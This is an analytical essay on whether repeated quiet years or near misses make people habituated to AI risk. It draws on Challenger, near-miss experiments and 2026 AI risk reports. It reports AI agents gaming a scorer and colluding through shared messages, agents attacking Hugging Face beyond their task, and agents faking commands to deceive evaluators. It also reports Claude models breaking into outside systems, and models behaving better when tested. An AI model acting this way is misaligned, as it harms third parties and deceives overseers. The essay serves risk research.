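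Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, reported in *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986) that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ran from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Before the accident, shuttles had returned safely from all 24 missions. The probability of that record was 79% if the engineers were right and nearly 100% if the managers were, so someone who began evenly split between the two figures should have become only 56% confident in the managers' figure. The eroded O-rings were evidence for the engineers' figure. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68, before it retired the fleet.

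Vaughan's case carries over well to AI companies, which also employ able engineers, work to a schedule and write their own standards. Its weakness is that she chose it because it ended in disaster. Organisations presumably often accept deviations that turn out to be harmless, but those cases rarely get written about, so hers can't show how often normalization is a mistake. The mistake did recur at NASA, where foam had been breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank for two decades before a piece fatally damaged Columbia in 2003.

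### Near misses in the laboratory

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested the idea in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, participants managed a Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on when a severe sandstorm was almost certain. All learned that driving through such a storm carried a 40% chance of catastrophic wheel failure. Half also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About 75% of that half chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

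In terms of the danger line, this looks like a change in tolerance, because everyone had the same figure for the risk. Dillon and Tinsley similarly argue that a near miss makes a given probability feel less dangerous. But some participants may have been reasoning well. Suppose the 40% is an average over sturdy rovers that never fail and weak ones that fail 80% of the time. A rover that has survived three storms is then almost certainly sturdy, and driving on is sensible. If the 40% already takes the earlier storms into account, surviving them is no further reason to drive on. Experiments on habituation and surveys about AI both need to specify in their instructions whether the stated risk already takes earlier near misses into account.

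In a second experiment, people judged a project manager who had cut corners on a spacecraft. They rated him about equally well whether nothing had gone wrong or only luck had saved the mission, but markedly worse when the same decisions ended in failure. The participants included students and NASA personnel, which suggests that expertise doesn't remove the effect.

Near misses can make people more or less cautious, depending on how obvious the danger is. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions such as whether to insure a house against flooding. People became less cautious after reading about a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, but more cautious after reading details that showed how close the disaster had come. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley,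 2016) found that American carriers between 1990 and 2007 improved after accidents and after near misses with obvious danger, but not after near misses that had looked harmless.

These later studies extend the finding to new settings, but they come from much the same team. A replication of the rover experiment by independent researchers would be more useful than another extension. The airline result probably applies best to AI, since it concerns real organisations with professional safety staff. It also suggests that how people describe an AI incident in the first weeks will affect whether they learn from it.

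### When the category stretches

Other research predicts movement the other way. Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some participants, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% during the session, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The same happened when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rarer. Neither warning people about the effect nor paying them to stay consistent prevented it.

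If alarming behaviour by AI became rarer, then, observers might start to count milder behaviour as dangerous, and their line would drift downward. Levari and colleagues also found that when blue dots became more common, people called fewer of the borderline ones blue. This finding is more relevant to AI in 2026, since publicly known incidents have become more frequent. If the same effect holds for AI, a break-in that would have caused a scandal in 2024 now passes as ordinary, and the line has drifted upward.

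Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions*, reproduced the effect when participants got no feedback. When participants were told after each answer whether they were right, the effect reversed, and they missed more of the rare targets. Trained professionals also miss more targets when they are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped mammograms with known cancers into radiologists' normal workload, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed about 30% of them. They missed about 12% of the same cancers in a set where half the cases had cancer.

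An engineer who reviews flagged AI transcripts all day and soon learns which alarms were false is in the same position as the radiologist, and may start to miss real ones. Levari's original result better fits a panel member who rates the danger of AI once a year, because she gets no feedback. But judging a dot in half a second is very different from forming a considered opinion about catastrophe, so these experiments are a reason to check for drift in either direction but not enough to predict it.

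### Why nothing has happened

A harmless record has at least three possible explanations, with different implications for the next model. The systems may have been too weak to do serious damage, safeguards may have stopped them, or they may have been *aligned*, meaning that they had no tendency to cause harm. The invented figures below show why the difference matters.

| Explanation | Risk from the next, stronger model | Weight, first observer | Weight, second observer |
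|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak | 30% | 60% | 15% |
| Safeguards worked | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| Aligned | 2% | 15% | 60% |
| Overall risk | | 21% | 8% |

Both observers have seen the same harmless year, and the first should be more than twice as worried about the next model.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report draws on all three explanations. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit some of the harm from any such misalignment. Its case for alignment relies partly on the harmless record of its earlier models. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow. If they did, experience with earlier models would be a poor guide.

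Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but they put this down mainly to the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

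That last doubt is about whether the methods would have revealed a danger. If they would have given much the same result for a dangerous model, their reassuring result is weak evidence. METR (2026) had raised a related problem in March, in its review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage. A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better during the test, so its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will act elsewhere.

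If METR is right that the record up to July 2026 is quiet because systems had limited capability, that record justifies almost no upward drift in the danger line. Limited capability is a reason to accept weak systems, but it doesn't justify accepting stronger ones. However, Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

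METR had far more access for a second review, which covered the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but adds that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. The danger is that people will see a model cross the threshold, notice that nothing bad follows, and conclude that the threshold was too strict, which is how NASA's engineers reasoned about the O-rings.

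Anthropic's own risk ratings have so far risen. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the rating for misalignment had gone from "very low" to "low", according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which connects the change to that year's hacking incidents. A company that was simply getting used to its products would be unlikely to raise its rating after another year without a catastrophe. But the later rating covers stronger models, so the ratings alone can't show whether Anthropic now sees more danger at a given level of capability.

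The same commentary mentions that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed at the time, in the classifiers that screen for help with known chemical and biological weapons. Anyone who attributed the absence of an attack in those months to the classifiers was crediting a safeguard that was partly missing.

### The Hugging Face incident

A serious incident can separate justified updating from habituation, because people who update on evidence should raise their risk estimates afterwards, while people who have grown used to the risk will find reasons not to.

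In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but some had received an impossible task by mistake. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents, while looking for ways to cheat, discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

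The agents had already worked out how to produce the answer to any of their tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would check how they had got the answer. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. Of 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task.

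To work out how far this should raise anyone's estimate, we have to drop the assumption, used in the formula for quiet years, that a safe system never raises an alarm. The person in the earlier example gave a 20% chance that this level of capability is dangerous, and a 30% chance that a dangerous level would produce such an incident within a year. Her new estimate depends on how likely she thinks the incident would have been anyway, from carelessly tested systems that pose no wider threat.

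| Chance of the incident if the level is safe | Estimate after the incident | Estimate after a quiet year instead |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 15.6% |
| 25% | 23% | 18.9% |

An optimist can fairly choose the bottom row, because the agents were trying to fool a scoring program, they showed no interest in power over people, and OpenAI had given them impossible tasks and an insecure container. But then she must also accept the last column. If careless testing alone would often cause such incidents, a year without one mostly means that testers were careful or lucky, so it should hardly reassure her. Someone who drops five points after every quiet year and gains three after a mass break-in is using a different row each time. That inconsistency is a better sign of habituation than either answer alone.

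Details of an incident can justify different rows. In four smaller cases, Anthropic's Claude models broke into outside computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error made this false. A well-meaning system might easily do the same, so these cases are weaker evidence about alignment than the behaviour of agents who knew they were out of bounds. Anthropic took the argument too far in a letter to Congress, which called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that the company later backed away from the letter, and that its chief executive has since agreed it could have handled the matter better.

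The record of incidents can also look cleaner than it is. One of Anthropic's four took place in January 2026, and the company identified it only in August, after a first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the set that contained it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but finding all four known cases is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a search that catches only 47% of such incidents.

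At OpenAI, agents worked on disguising their own records. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained faked commands, all on a small scale and apparently meant to deceive the scorer. Faked commands would also mislead a human reader. If more sophisticated fakes hid a third of future incidents, visibility of 30% would fall to 20%, and a quiet year would lower an estimate of 20% to 16.7% instead of 14.9%. Quiet years after July 2026 may therefore be weaker evidence than quiet years before it.

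### Estimates from before and after

Nobody appears to have published risk estimates from the same people before and after the incident. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's catastrophe questions from May and June 2026 and the Institute for Security and Technology's survey would both serve as baselines, but nobody has published a repeat of either.

In a June progress report, METR (2026) judged that AI agents inside the leading companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without the company's permission. Someone who held that view in June should have been less surprised by the July events than most people were, and should have shifted less in response. A small shift after an incident can therefore mean either that a person has become habituated or that she expected it. To tell which, an analyst needs to know what she expected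 beforehand.

The panel could still repeat its May and June questions, but the answers become harder to interpret each month. Since July, OpenAI has paused parts of Astra's training and then released the model, AI has settled famous problems in mathematics, and six companies have signed an accord with the White House. Any of these could cause a rise in early 2027.

### Writing the update down first

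The best available check is to ask people in advance how much a specific event would change their minds, then compare their answers with how much they change their minds if it happens. For example, an expert might record four numbers about an event that an outside judge could confirm, such as AI agents breaking into another company's systems without instructions within the next year.

| Recorded in advance | |
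|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 10% |
| Chance of the event within a year | 20% |
| Risk if it happens | 18% |
| Risk if it doesn't | 8% |

The two later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to today's estimate: 0.2 × 18% + 0.8 × 8% = 10%. Many people's first answers will fail this test, and the interviewer can let them revise. A slow decline over several quiet years does not prove habituation, because an expert who expects rare, large rises should also expect frequent, small falls in between.

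A year later she gives a new estimate without seeing her old answers. Divide the change she made by the change she planned.

- If the event happened and she says 11%, she has moved one point out of a planned eight, a ratio of about 0.13.
- If it didn't happen and she says 4%, she has moved six points where she planned two, a ratio of 3.

One person's ratio means little, since they may have learned other things during the year. Across a few hundred people and several events, much of that noise averages out. Ratios well below 1 after bad news and well above 1 after quiet years would indicate habituation. Ratios near 1 in both cases would mean that people are changing their minds as they said they would. Ratios above 1 after bad news and below 1 after quiet years would indicate growing alarm, which may be no more justified by the evidence than habituation.

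But other news that reaches everyone won't average out. Repeating the survey within two weeks of the event leaves less time for such news to affect the answers. New panel members can also help, if organisers give them a dossier of the facts before they answer. If veterans are far calmer than newcomers with the same evidence, familiarity may be the reason, though veterans may also know things the dossier leaves out.

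Real events rarely match the ones described in advance, so someone who doesn't update as predicted may have a good reason or may just be making an excuse. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, for example, could fairly say that the Hugging Face attack wasn't the demonstration they had asked for. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by recording how people expect to update on several versions of an event, from mild to severe, and having an independent judge decide which version has occurred before anyone answers again.

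Even a perfect ratio shows only that a person kept to her plan, and the plan may have been a bad one. For example, someone who writes down that nothing could change her estimate will pass every year. Analysts should therefore publish the planned changes too, so that others can debate whether a mass break-in should move an estimate by eight points or half a point.

It would be easiest to start with the biosecurity experts who recorded such numbers for an AI that matches top virologists, since AI has already reached that level. Companies could make similar advance records in their safety policies. OpenAI paused some training after the July attack, but it doesn't seem to have published beforehand what it would do after such an incident, so outsiders can't tell whether the pause was longer or shorter than the company would once have thought necessary.
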